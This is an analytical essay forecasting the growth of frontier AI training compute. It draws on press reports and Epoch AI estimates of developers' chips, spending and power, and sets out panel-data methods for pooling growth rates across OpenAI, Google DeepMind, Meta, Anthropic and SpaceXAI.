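Press reports allow only a rough estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days and a cost of 500 million to 1 billion dollars. OpenAI has not confirmed either figure. The cost is not independent evidence, because it was calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the duration and an assumed hourly price. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chips were from the Grace Blackwell generation. One such chip, the GB200, has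 a peak speed of 2.5e15 FLOP per second in a 16-bit format, about 2.5 times that of an H100. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, 100,000 GB200s would perform 6e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP in 90 to 120 days.

That range is about three to six times the estimate for GPT-4.5, or growth of 2.0x to 3.3x a year. If compute had grown from GPT-4.5 at the trend rate of 5.3x a year, it would have reached 2.6e27 FLOP by September 2026. At 2.5x a year, the bottom of OpenAI's interval, it would have reached 8e26. The estimate for Astra therefore seems to fit slow growth better than a full return to trend. But an 8-bit number format would double the chips' peak speed and bring the top of the range up to the trend, and the calculation is too rough to tell which is right.

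### Estimates of total capacity

Because there are so few estimates of training runs, a forecaster can instead use the total computing capacity that each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about 17-fold growth in two years, or 4.1x a year.

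The estimates start from the 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power that OpenAI reported. Epoch AI converts power to computing capacity by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had recently sold, then dividing the added power among the chip types according to how much each needs (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Capacity grew faster than power because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

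If OpenAI's early figure of 0.2 gigawatts was rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25, its power grew by between 2.8x and 3.6x a year. The choice of method affects the growth rate more. Epoch AI's alternative estimate of OpenAI's capacity, based on its cloud spending, is 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, which would put 2025 growth at 3.2x instead of 4.5x.

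The documentation covers five developers, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its figures differ slightly from those in the announcement. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the errors for the two years are independent.

| Developer | End of 2024, thousand H100e (90% interval) | End of 2025, thousand H100e (90% interval) | Growth in 2025 | Rough 90% range for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
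| OpenAI | 384 (276 to 485) | 1,740 (1,250 to 2,190) | 4.5x | 3.0x to 6.7x |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214 to 775) | 1,580 (1,010 to 2,550) | 3.8x | 1.7x to 8.3x |
| Anthropic | 209 (145 to 298) | 1,190 (842 to 1,720) | 5.7x | 3.4x to 9.4x |
| Meta | 248 (124 to 480) | 996 (606 to 1,640) | 4.0x | 1.7x to 9.3x |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171 to 237) | 635 (587 to 787) | 3.1x | 2.5x to 3.9x |

All five ranges include growth of 3.5x, so the apparent differences between developers could be estimation errors. SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because the company has disclosed how many chips its main data centres hold. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the parent company's chips went to frontier AI. It put DeepMind's share of Google's chips in 2024 at 25 to 75 per cent and called this "a fairly unprincipled guess". A wrong guess for both years would partly cancel out in the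 growth rate, so the ranges for those two developers are probably too wide.

Anthropic's 5.7x needs particular caution because it combines two methods. The 2024 figure comes from reported spending, while the 2025 figure comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, estimated Anthropic's power for OpenAI's own investors. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, also reports more uncertainty about Anthropic's capacity than about OpenAI's.

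### Estimates of compute spending

Spending data are more recent. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent 433 million dollars in 2023 and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly 40 billion. These figures imply growth of about 4.2x a year, close to the published rate.

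Growth between those endpoints was uneven. The reported totals of 2.5 billion dollars for 2024 and 6.8 billion for 2025 imply growth of 5.8x in 2024 and 2.7x in 2025. From 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, growth was nearly 5x a year. A single contract can account for much of a jump like this. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for 1.25 billion dollars a month, or 3.75 billion a quarter.

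Figures from Anthropic's share prospectus give a similar average. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that compute costs were 251 per cent of Anthropic's revenue of 376 million dollars in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 per cent of its revenue of 11.6 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026. Quarterly compute spending therefore grew from 0.94 billion to 5.6 billion dollars, or 4.1x a year.

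OpenAI's cloud spending was 6.8 billion dollars in 2024 and 16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's documentation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend 50 billion in 2026. On these figures, spending grew 2.4x in 2025 and would grow 3.1x in 2026.

### From a company's chips to its largest run

A company's total capacity relates to its largest training run through

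$$C_{\text{run}} = H \times s \times d \times r$$

where H is capacity in H100e, s is the share of it that the run uses, d is the duration, and r is the computing speed that the run achieves per H100e. The growth factors multiply. If capacity grows 4x in a year and the share halves, the largest run only doubles, assuming the same duration and achieved speed.

The share appears to have fallen at OpenAI. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, when it had around 200,000 H100e, judging from estimates for earlier and later dates. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have been 20 to 50 per cent of that. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100e, or about 15 per cent of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. Between the two dates, OpenAI's total capacity grew almost ninefold, but its largest cluster for a single run grew only about 2.5-fold to sixfold.

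Serving users accounts for part of the difference. OpenAI's R&D made up about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If chips followed the same split, its R&D capacity grew about 3x in 2025 while its total capacity grew 4.5x. Anthropic may instead have reduced the share of compute it uses to serve users. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at 4.1 billion dollars for R&D and 2.7 billion for inference, which makes inference 40 per cent of the total. In November 2026, Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, put the share of Anthropic's capacity that served paying customers at about 25 per cent. The two figures may use different definitions, but developers whose total capacity grows at the same rate can still differ in how fast their training compute grows.

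A company may also use only part of a large cluster for its biggest run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 but trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000.

Spending is a less direct guide than capacity because prices change. OpenAI's spending grew 2.4x in 2025, while its estimated capacity grew 4.5x. This is partly because the spending figures are totals for the year and the capacity figures are for its last day, but newer chips also provided more computing per dollar. Prices then rose in 2026, and rising prices make spending grow faster than capacity. The podcaster Dwarkesh noted in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that short-term rental prices had risen by more than 40 per cent since February, and that Google was paying SpaceX about twice the short-term rate.

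### Should developers grow at the same rate?

Developers share many suppliers, so a new generation of chips, or a fault in one, affects several developers at about the same time. OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia chips, while Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's. In early 2025, overheating reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months. Global supply also limits how long the leading developers can all increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

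Competition gives developers a reason to match one another's computing capacity. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* reports that Amodei said his company was buying an amount of compute comparable to that of the biggest players. But developers with similar capacity need not use similar amounts of compute for their training runs. According to Epoch AI, competition was one reason OpenAI released a smaller GPT-5 instead of waiting for a larger one.

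Developers also copy methods that work. After reasoning models appeared, several companies put more effort into post-training, and leading models from both OpenAI and Anthropic stayed within three times GPT-4's compute. Such imitation makes developers' compute growth speed up and slow down together, even if their long-run growth rates differ.

Developers that enter at different times are less likely to share a common growth rate, because a late entrant grows faster until it catches up. Differences in funding also make a common rate less likely. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, while Anthropic's rose ninefold in 2025 and more than tripled again in the first quarter of 2026. Compute may not follow revenue closely, however, because developers can borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing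 bottleneck AI compute?* identified nearly 50 billion dollars of debt financing for Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged.

Companies also differ in how much risk they can take. Amodei said that buying a trillion dollars of compute for the end of 2027 would bankrupt Anthropic if revenue reached only 800 billion. Google and Meta can pay for chips out of their advertising income, but their AI laboratories compete for those chips with other parts of the business. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 280,000 H100e, which reduced its own laboratory's capacity and increased a rival's.

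Among developers that stay at the frontier, these differences are more likely to produce temporary gaps in growth than permanent ones. If spending kept growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's would double every 2.4 years. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at an annual rate of close to 40 billion dollars, compared with the 50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in the whole year. Much of Anthropic's faster growth may therefore have been catching up, and forecasters would need a reason to expect Anthropic to pull far ahead before extending that growth for several years.

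## Pooled, separate and partially pooled models of several developers

A forecaster with a few models from each of several developers can estimate a separate growth rate for each developer, one rate for all of them, or something in between. Economists have long studied this choice for panels, which are datasets that follow several units over time. No published study appears to have fitted a full panel model to training compute. Epoch AI estimated growth rates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in three separate regressions, but the published figures are enough for a rough panel calculation.

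### From separate lines to a shared slope

For the j-th model from developer i, the general equation is

$$\ln C_{ij} = a_i + b_i\,t_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here t is the release date in years, a is the developer's level, b is its growth rate and e is the error. With natural logarithms, a slope that is 0.1 higher means a yearly growth factor about 10 per cent larger. Growth of 5x a year is a slope of 1.61, and one OOM is 2.30 log units.

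Separate regressions assume nothing about how similar the developers are. In the earlier example of five models in three years, the slope has a standard error of 0.29 log units, so estimated growth of 5x a year has an interval of 2.5x to 10x. Every developer's growth rate in such a panel has an interval about this wide.

At the other extreme, fitting one line to all the models assumes that developers share both a level and a slope. This can give the wrong growth rate even when every developer grows at the same rate. Suppose two developers both grow at 4x a year and each releases five models over three years. The second starts two years later and uses a fifth as much compute as the first at any given date. A single line through all ten models gives growth of only 2.7x a year, because the later models come mostly from the smaller developer.

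Giving each developer its own level but a common slope avoids this error. Economists call the result the fixed-effects estimator, and it is a weighted average of the separate slopes:

$$\hat b_{\text{common}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,\hat b_i}{\sum_i S_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_j (t_{ij}-\bar t_i)^2$$

With five developers and five models each, the standard error falls from 0.29 to 0.13, and the interval around 5x narrows to between 4.0x and 6.3x. Longer series get much more weight, so a developer with one model a year for twelve years counts about five times as much as a developer with one a year for seven.

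Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2023), in *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting*, point out that estimating a separate level for every unit can reduce accuracy overall. For training compute, separate levels for each developer are probably worthwhile, because five models are enough to estimate a developer's level to within a factor of about 1.4, whereas GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month, differ by a factor of six on Epoch AI's estimates.

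### Letting slopes differ in moderation

Pesaran and Smith (1995) proposed the mean-group estimator, which averages the separate slopes and gives every developer equal weight, however short its series. The standard error comes from the spread of the slopes, so the method allows developers to differ. With five developers, though, the forecaster has to estimate that spread from only five slopes. The average describes a typical developer, so a forecaster interested in Meta still has to decide how typical Meta is.

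The random-coefficients model, which Swamy introduced in 1970, treats the developers' true slopes as draws from a distribution with mean b and standard deviation σ_b. Hsiao and Pesaran (2004), in *Random Coefficient Panel Data Models*, review it and show that the best estimate of the mean is again a weighted average:

$$\bar b = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat b_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_b^2 + s_i^2}$$

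where s_i is the standard error of developer i's own slope. If the true slopes are identical, precise estimates dominate. If they differ widely, every developer counts about equally, and the result approaches the mean-group average.

The difficulty is estimating the spread, σ_b. Estimated slopes vary both because developers differ and because each estimate contains error, so Swamy subtracted the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimated slopes. The result can be negative, and would be about 39 per cent of the time with five developers, five models each and a true spread of 0.2. Swamy's remedy was to skip the subtraction, which overstates the spread when series are short.

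The same quantities give a compromise estimate for each developer:

$$b_i^{*} = H_i\,\hat b_i + (1-H_i)\,\bar b, \qquad H_i = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+s_i^2}$$

This is partial pooling, or shrinkage. Suppose one developer's five models suggest growth of 10x a year when the average is 5x. With a spread of 0.2, H is 0.32, and the estimate shrinks to 6.2x. As the developer releases more models, s falls and its own record gets more weight. Hsiao and Pesaran note that the formula matches a hierarchical Bayesian model that Lindley and Smith published in 1972. A full Bayesian analysis also gives σ_b a prior distribution, describing the forecaster's beliefs before seeing the data. The prior rules out negative variances, but with five developers it largely determines how much the estimates shrink.

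Developers might instead fall into a few types. Bonhomme and Manresa (2015) developed a method that sorts units into groups with shared paths over time, choosing the grouping that minimizes squared errors. A version for slopes would give each group its own growth rate. Zhang (2020), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Grouped Random Effects in Panel Data*, warns that the usual criteria for choosing the number of groups may fail when the series are short. For example, if five developers had identical true growth and each slope had a standard error of 0.29, estimation error alone would make the fitted growth factor of the three fastest about 1.5 times that of the two slowest.

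Zhang estimates the number of groups along with the model's other parameters and lets the analyst supply beliefs about which units belong together. A forecaster might, for example, group Google and Meta, which have advertising income, separately from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a group of two would only reduce the standard error from 0.29 to 0.21.

### Testing whether developers share a slope

An F-test of slope homogeneity, the hypothesis that all developers share one growth rate, resembles the Chow test for a break, with developers in place of periods:

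$$F = \frac{(S_{\text{common}}-S_{\text{separate}})/(N-1)}{S_{\text{separate}}/(n-2N)}$$

N is the number of developers and n is the total number of AI models. One sum of squared errors comes from a regression with a common slope, and the other from a regression with a separate slope for each developer. Both regressions give each developer its own level. For five developers with five AI models each, F must exceed 3.06 to reject a common slope at the 5 per cent level.

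The test has little power on a panel this small. If the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2 and typical growth is 5x a year, nine developers in ten grow at between 3.6x and 6.9x a year. The test would detect these differences only 13 per cent of the time. For it to detect them 80 per cent of the time, the standard deviation would have to be 0.74, which means that a developer one standard deviation above the average would grow at more than twice the average factor.

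Pesaran and Yamagata (2005), in *Testing Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels*, built a test for panels with many units. It measures how far the separate slopes lie from a pooled slope, giving more weight to precisely estimated slopes, and compares a standardised total with the normal distribution. This comparison is valid only as both the number of units, N, and the number of periods, T, become large. If the errors are non-normal, √N/T must also approach zero. For five developers and five periods, it is 0.45. The test also cannot handle errors that persist over time or vary in size, and training compute may have both problems. Blomquist and Westerlund (2013), in *Testing slope homogeneity in large panels with serial correlation*, generalised the test to handle such errors, but their version is still designed for large panels.

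Another approach, the Hausman test, checks whether the pooled slope and the mean-group average differ by more than chance would explain. Hsiao and Pesaran explain that the test doesn't work when the slopes vary independently of the explanatory variables, because both estimators then converge to the same average whether or not the slopes differ. If all developers released models on the same dates, the two estimates would be identical.

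### When pooling gives better forecasts

A forecaster doesn't need to know whether developers' growth rates are exactly equal. The practical matter is which estimate has the smaller error. Suppose that every developer's own slope has standard error s, that the true slopes have spread σ_b, and that errors are independent across developers. The expected squared errors in one developer's growth rate are

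$$\text{own slope: } s^2, \qquad \text{average slope: } \left(1-\frac1N\right)\sigma_b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}$$

The average slope has less sampling error, but it misses whatever is particular to that developer. It wins if

$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)\sigma_b^2 < \left(1-\frac1N\right)s^2$$

or simply σ_b < s. Pooling therefore gives the better forecast when the spread of true slopes is smaller than the standard error of a developer's own slope. The number of developers cancels out, although having more of them makes the gain larger. The rule has the same form as the one for including old data after a break, and it likewise holds at every forecast horizon.

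The table gives typical errors in the slope, in log units a year, for five developers with five models each. The errors in the last column are for a forecaster who knows the spread.

| Spread of true slopes | Own slope | Average slope | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

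Over three years, an error of 0.29 log units a year compounds to a factor of 2.4, and an error of 0.20 compounds to a factor of 1.8.

This rule and a homogeneity test can lead to different choices. At a spread of 0.29, where pooled and separate slopes forecast equally well, the F-test would reject a common slope only 24 per cent of the time. At somewhat larger spreads, an analyst who pooled whenever the test failed to reject would usually choose the worse forecast. In a panel with hundreds of units, the analyst would instead use separate slopes when pooling would forecast better, because the test detects differences too small to matter for forecasting.

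Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, derived the rule for more general panels. They showed that the squared error of pooled forecasts exceeds that of separate forecasts by approximately

$$\Delta - \frac{h}{T}$$

where Δ is the cost of ignoring differences between units and h/T is the cost of estimating each unit separately from T periods. Longer series reduce the second cost but not the first, so separate forecasts eventually win. In the simplest case, the combination with the smallest error gives the separate forecast a weight of Δ ÷ (Δ + h/T), which has the same form as the shrinkage weight H.

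They then compared the methods on two sets of economic data. For house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, separate forecasts had the largest error in more than half of the areas. Pooling reduced the average squared error by 8 per cent. Partial pooling did better still and beat separate forecasts in over 90 per cent of areas. For 187 components of consumer price inflation, differences between series mattered more. Pooled forecasts were the worst for 40 per cent of the components and the best for 20 per cent. A partial-pooling method called empirical Bayes, which estimates the spread from the data, beat separate forecasts for 98 per cent of components and was never the worst.

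These results favour partial pooling as a default for short series, but compute panels violate several of the theory's assumptions. Pesaran and colleagues assume many independent units and predictors whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, whereas a calendar date only increases. A forecaster can avoid the problem with dates by modelling growth between successive runs instead of levels, as in a random walk. But for a developer as volatile as the six large runs behind the earlier three-year projection, with yearly shocks of about 0.53 log units, the forecaster would need seven years of data to reduce the standard error of the estimated growth rate to 0.2.

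Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, developed a confidence interval for the difference between pooled and separate forecast errors. They argue that identical slopes are sufficient for pooling but not necessary. Their method starts with the average squared gap between forecasts from the pooled slope and from the separate slopes. This gap overstates the error from pooling because it includes sampling error in the separate slopes. Subtracting an estimate of that sampling variance once leaves the error from pooling. Subtracting it again gives the difference between the pooling error and the error from separate estimation, so a negative result favours pooling.

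In simulations with 100 or 500 units and 10 to 80 periods, the method's 95 per cent interval usually contained the true difference at least 95 per cent of the time when errors were independent. With moderately persistent errors, 500 units and 15 periods, it did so 87 per cent of the time. The method relies on having many units and assumes that the forecast doesn't extrapolate far beyond the existing data. Neither condition holds for forecasts of training compute.

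### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Epoch AI's growth rates for three companies are enough for a rough version of these calculations. Each standard error below is the width of the company's interval in natural logs divided by 3.29, which assumes that all three are 90 per cent intervals. The weights are inversely proportional to the squared standard errors.

| Company | Growth per year | Slope | Standard error | Weight |
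|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.3x | 1.67 | 0.43 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9x | 1.59 | 0.14 | 66% |
| Meta | 7.1x | 1.96 | 0.23 | 27% |

The pooled slope is 1.69, or growth of 5.4x a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.5x to 6.6x. Google DeepMind's long series has two thirds of the weight in this estimate. The mean-group average, which weights the companies equally, is 5.7x a year.

The statistic for testing a common slope from published estimates is

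$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(\hat b_i-\hat b_{\text{pooled}})^2}{s_i^2} = 1.9$$

With three companies, Q has two degrees of freedom and must exceed 5.99 to reject a common slope at the 5 per cent level. If all three grew at the same rate, Q would be at least 1.9 by chance 38 per cent of the time. If Meta's interval is an 80 per cent interval, its standard error is 0.29, the pooled rate is 5.3x and Q is 1.3, so the test still does not reject a common slope.

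However, a test on these data could miss large differences. The difference between the OpenAI and Google DeepMind slopes has a standard error of 0.45. A test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, or 1.26 log units, which means that one company's yearly growth factor is about 3.5 times the other's. If Google DeepMind's training compute grew at 4.9x a year, OpenAI's would have to grow at more than 17x or less than 1.4x for the test to have that chance.

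For these companies, Swamy's estimate of the variance of true slopes is negative because it subtracts the average squared standard error, 0.08, from the variance of the estimated slopes, 0.04. Without the subtraction, the spread is 0.20, a reasonable assumption that the data don't establish. The next table shows how the growth estimates change with the assumed spread. In the bottom row, the spread has no limit, so each company keeps its own slope.

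| Assumed spread | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4x | 5.4x | 5.4x |
| 0.1 | 5.5x | 5.3x | 5.8x |
| 0.2 | 5.6x | 5.1x | 6.2x |
| 0.4 | 5.5x | 5.0x | 6.7x |
| No limit | 5.3x | 4.9x | 7.1x |

With a spread of 0.2, Meta's growth shrinks from 7.1x to 6.2x a year, or to 6.0x if its interval is an 80 per cent one. At 6.2x a year, Meta's compute would grow about 240-fold over three years instead of 358-fold. The 90 per cent interval for its growth rate becomes 4.6x to 8.4x. Google DeepMind's estimate depends mostly on its own data (H is 0.66), while OpenAI's depends mostly on the other developers' data (H is 0.18).

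Kutta and colleagues' reasoning also favours pooling here. The slopes' mean squared distance from their plain average is 0.03, far below twice the average sampling variance, 0.17. Much of that variance comes from OpenAI's imprecise slope, so the result gives little indication of whether pooling would improve the forecast for Google DeepMind.

The three series also cover different periods, and Google DeepMind's includes the fast growth before 2018 that OpenAI's mostly misses. Using the 3.5x a year from Epoch AI's kinked trend as Google DeepMind's rate raises the pooled rate from 5.4x to 5.9x, even though it lowers Google DeepMind's own rate. The pooled rate rises because the kinked estimate is less precise and gets less weight, which increases Meta's share to 63 per cent. Fitting all companies over the same years would avoid the mismatch in periods, but it would leave fewer models and wider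 intervals.

### Shocks that reach several developers

The calculations so far treat the developers' errors as independent. A delayed generation of chips, however, can hold back several developers in the same year. If every pair of slope errors has correlation ρ, the average of N slopes has variance

$$s^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

With five developers and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average slope is 0.23 instead of 0.13. The five series then contain about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

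Shared shocks also weaken the case for pooling, because averaging can't remove an error that all the developers have in common. The condition for pooling to win becomes

$$\sigma_b^2 < (1-\rho)\,s^2$$

For the five-model example, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the break-even spread from 0.29 to 0.21. Shared shocks also push the estimated slopes in the same direction, making the slopes look more alike than they would with independent errors. A homogeneity test that ignores this correlation rejects too rarely, so Q = 1.9 for the three companies could be too low.

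One way to model such shocks is to split each error into a common factor f and a part specific to the developer:

$$e_{ij} = \lambda_i\,f(t_{ij}) + u_{ij}$$

The loading λ measures how strongly a developer responds to the common factor. OpenAI would have a larger loading on Nvidia's delays than Google DeepMind, which uses Google's own chips. Hsiao and Pesaran describe a method by Pesaran that replaces the unknown factor with the average across all units in each period. This works for large panels with regular dates, but in many quarters only one or two AI developers release a large model, and sometimes none does.

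A simpler option is to give each year its own effect, shared by all developers. These effects absorb common shocks, but they also absorb the common trend, since they can fit steady growth just as well. The model could then show whether Meta grew faster than OpenAI, but not how fast either will grow.

### Breaks and new entrants

Developers may also change their growth rates together or one at a time. A kink at date T_b adds a term to the equation:

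$$\ln C_{ij} = a_i + b_i\,t_{ij} + d_i\,\max(0,\,t_{ij}-T_b) + e_{ij}$$

If the change d and its date are the same for every developer, pooling makes the break easier to find. In the earlier example of growth at 4.2x a year and six estimates after January 2024, a single series could reliably reveal only a fall below 1.9x or a rise above 9.4x. With six estimates from each of four developers and independent errors, those limits would narrow to 2.8x and 6.3x. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 between developers, the limits would be about 2.2x and 8.0x.

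If one of five developers stops increasing its training compute and the others continue, a model with a common break will estimate a modest slowdown for all five, so its forecasts will be too low for four developers and too high for the fifth. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 could be a change specific to OpenAI or an early sign of a general shift towards post-training. Partial pooling of the changes d_i would allow for both possibilities, but one or two AI models per developer after the break are too few to estimate how much the changes differ.

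New entrants need their own treatment while they catch up. Treating xAI's first models as ordinary data would raise the average slope and exaggerate the spread. A panel model can instead tie each developer's growth to its distance from the frontier:

$$\ln C_{i,t}-\ln C_{i,t-1} = g + \kappa\,(f_{t-1}-\ln C_{i,t-1}) + e_{i,t}$$

Here g is the growth of the frontier, f now stands for the logarithm of frontier compute, and κ governs how fast the gap closes. Suppose the frontier grows at 4.2x a year, a newcomer starts 30-fold behind, and κ is 0.5. The newcomer would grow by 23x in its first year, 9.8x in its second and 6.4x in its third. If developers share the same κ, a forecaster can use the history of earlier entrants to predict when the next one will slow down.

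In this catch-up model, gaps between surviving competitors also tend to close over the long run, whereas permanently separate slopes eventually widen them. If those slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, a developer one standard deviation above average pulls ahead of the average by a factor of 1.8 in three years and 7.4 in ten. Hsiao and Pesaran mention a related proposal by Pesaran, Shin and Smith, in which units share long-run coefficients but differ in their short-run movements. Competition and shared suppliers make that assumption plausible for developers that stay at the frontier, but a company that runs out of money or sells its chips to a rival would violate it.

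### From developers to the largest run

The frontier is the largest training compute across developers, which is usually higher than the highest of their separate central forecasts. Suppose five developers have the same central forecast, and each forecast has a typical error of a factor of three. The largest of the five outcomes will average, on a log scale, 3.6 times the central forecast if the errors are independent, or 2.5 times if they have a correlation of 0.5.

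Few developers are that evenly matched, but even a second developer raises the expected maximum. At the pooled rate of 5.4x a year, GPT-4.5's 2.1e26 FLOP in February 2025 corresponds to about 3.9e26 in July, when xAI released Grok 4 at 5.0e26. If both companies continued at that rate, with independent errors of a factor of three, OpenAI would have a 43 per cent chance of having the larger run in mid-2028. The expected maximum, again on a log scale, would be about 1.6 times the central forecast for xAI.

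A forecaster would simulate many futures. Each simulation would draw a common growth rate, a deviation for each developer, and both shared and developer-specific shocks, then record the largest run across developers. It should also let developers enter and leave. The growth rates must be those of individual developers. A rate fitted to the field's largest runs already includes the gains from changes of leader, so applying it to every developer and then taking the maximum would count those gains twice.

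Missing data can also raise the forecast of the maximum. The last large Google DeepMind model on Epoch AI's list dates from February 2024, so the forecast interval for the company's next run has to be wide. A wider interval gives Google DeepMind a larger chance of a very large run in the simulation, which raises the expected maximum even if the central forecast for the company stays the same.

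## Projections from chips, money, power and training time

A forecast that extrapolates from past training compute, for the whole field or for single developers, can change only after the trend in the data does. Forecasters can instead project each input in the hardware formula for a single run separately: the number of chips, their peak speed, utilisation and training time. Multiplying the yearly growth factors of these four inputs gives the yearly growth factor of compute. Forecasters can then work out how long each input can keep growing, and may predict a slowdown before it appears in any model's training compute.

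### Which inputs drove past growth

Epoch AI fitted a separate log-linear trend to each of three inputs, using models that ranked in the top ten by training compute since 2018. Each input's share of total growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

| Input | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
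| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3x a year, which was not statistically different from the direct estimate.

Only 22 models had an estimate of utilisation. Among them, utilisation rose about 1.1x a year, which would account for about 7 per cent of the growth in compute, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was so small. Utilisation also has little room to grow, since large runs already reach 30 to 50 per cent and the limit is 100 per cent.

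Each factor's share of growth is fairly stable. Using only the top five models raises the share from the number of chips from 40 to 48 per cent. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year and changes little else.

### How long a run can last

Training time is the input with the clearest limit. A developer that starts a run commits to the chips and methods of that date, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. Suppose that a developer has a fixed release date T and chooses a start date S. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, what the run achieves per dollar is proportional to

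$$e^{gS}\,(T-S)$$

A later start raises the first factor and shortens the second. The product is largest when the run lasts 1/g years.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. The rate g is therefore ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90 per cent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it is wide mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

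In an earlier version of the argument, growing budgets were also a reason to wait. If spending on runs grew 3.5x a year and a developer had to fix its budget at the start, the best run length would fall to about 4.5 months. Epoch AI now gives this effect less weight, because developers can probably add new chips in the middle of a run.

The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The trend implies about seven months for a model released in September 2026, but recent runs may already have fallen behind it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, reportedly trained for only three to four months.

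If training time stopped growing and nothing else compensated, compute growth would fall from 5x a year to 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6x. Over three years, compute would grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several sites, so a limit on training time would slow compute growth only if the number of chips were also hard to increase.

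### The largest sites and their power

For training compute to keep growing 5x a year while training time grows 1.4x, the computing power of the cluster behind the largest run has to grow 3.6x a year. The largest data centres have grown almost that fast. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year.

Plans for the next two years show slower growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to take the record in July with 1.1 million H100e. Google's Goodnight site was due to pass it in October 2027 with 2.0 million, followed by a site in Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million in November and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. Extending the seven-month doubling to January 2028 would give about 5.2 million.

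Newly announced data centres are unlikely to add computing capacity by early 2028. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so one begun in November 2026 would open around the end of 2028. But existing projects could still expand. By November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e, well above what it had expected for July.

For a rough projection from these plans, suppose a developer starts a run on all of Hyperion's planned chips in January 2028, with 40 per cent utilisation and the H100's usual peak speed. A four-month run would use 1.5e28 FLOP and finish around May, while an 8.6-month run would use 3.3e28 FLOP and finish around September. These totals imply growth of 3.4x to 3.7x a year from Grok 4.

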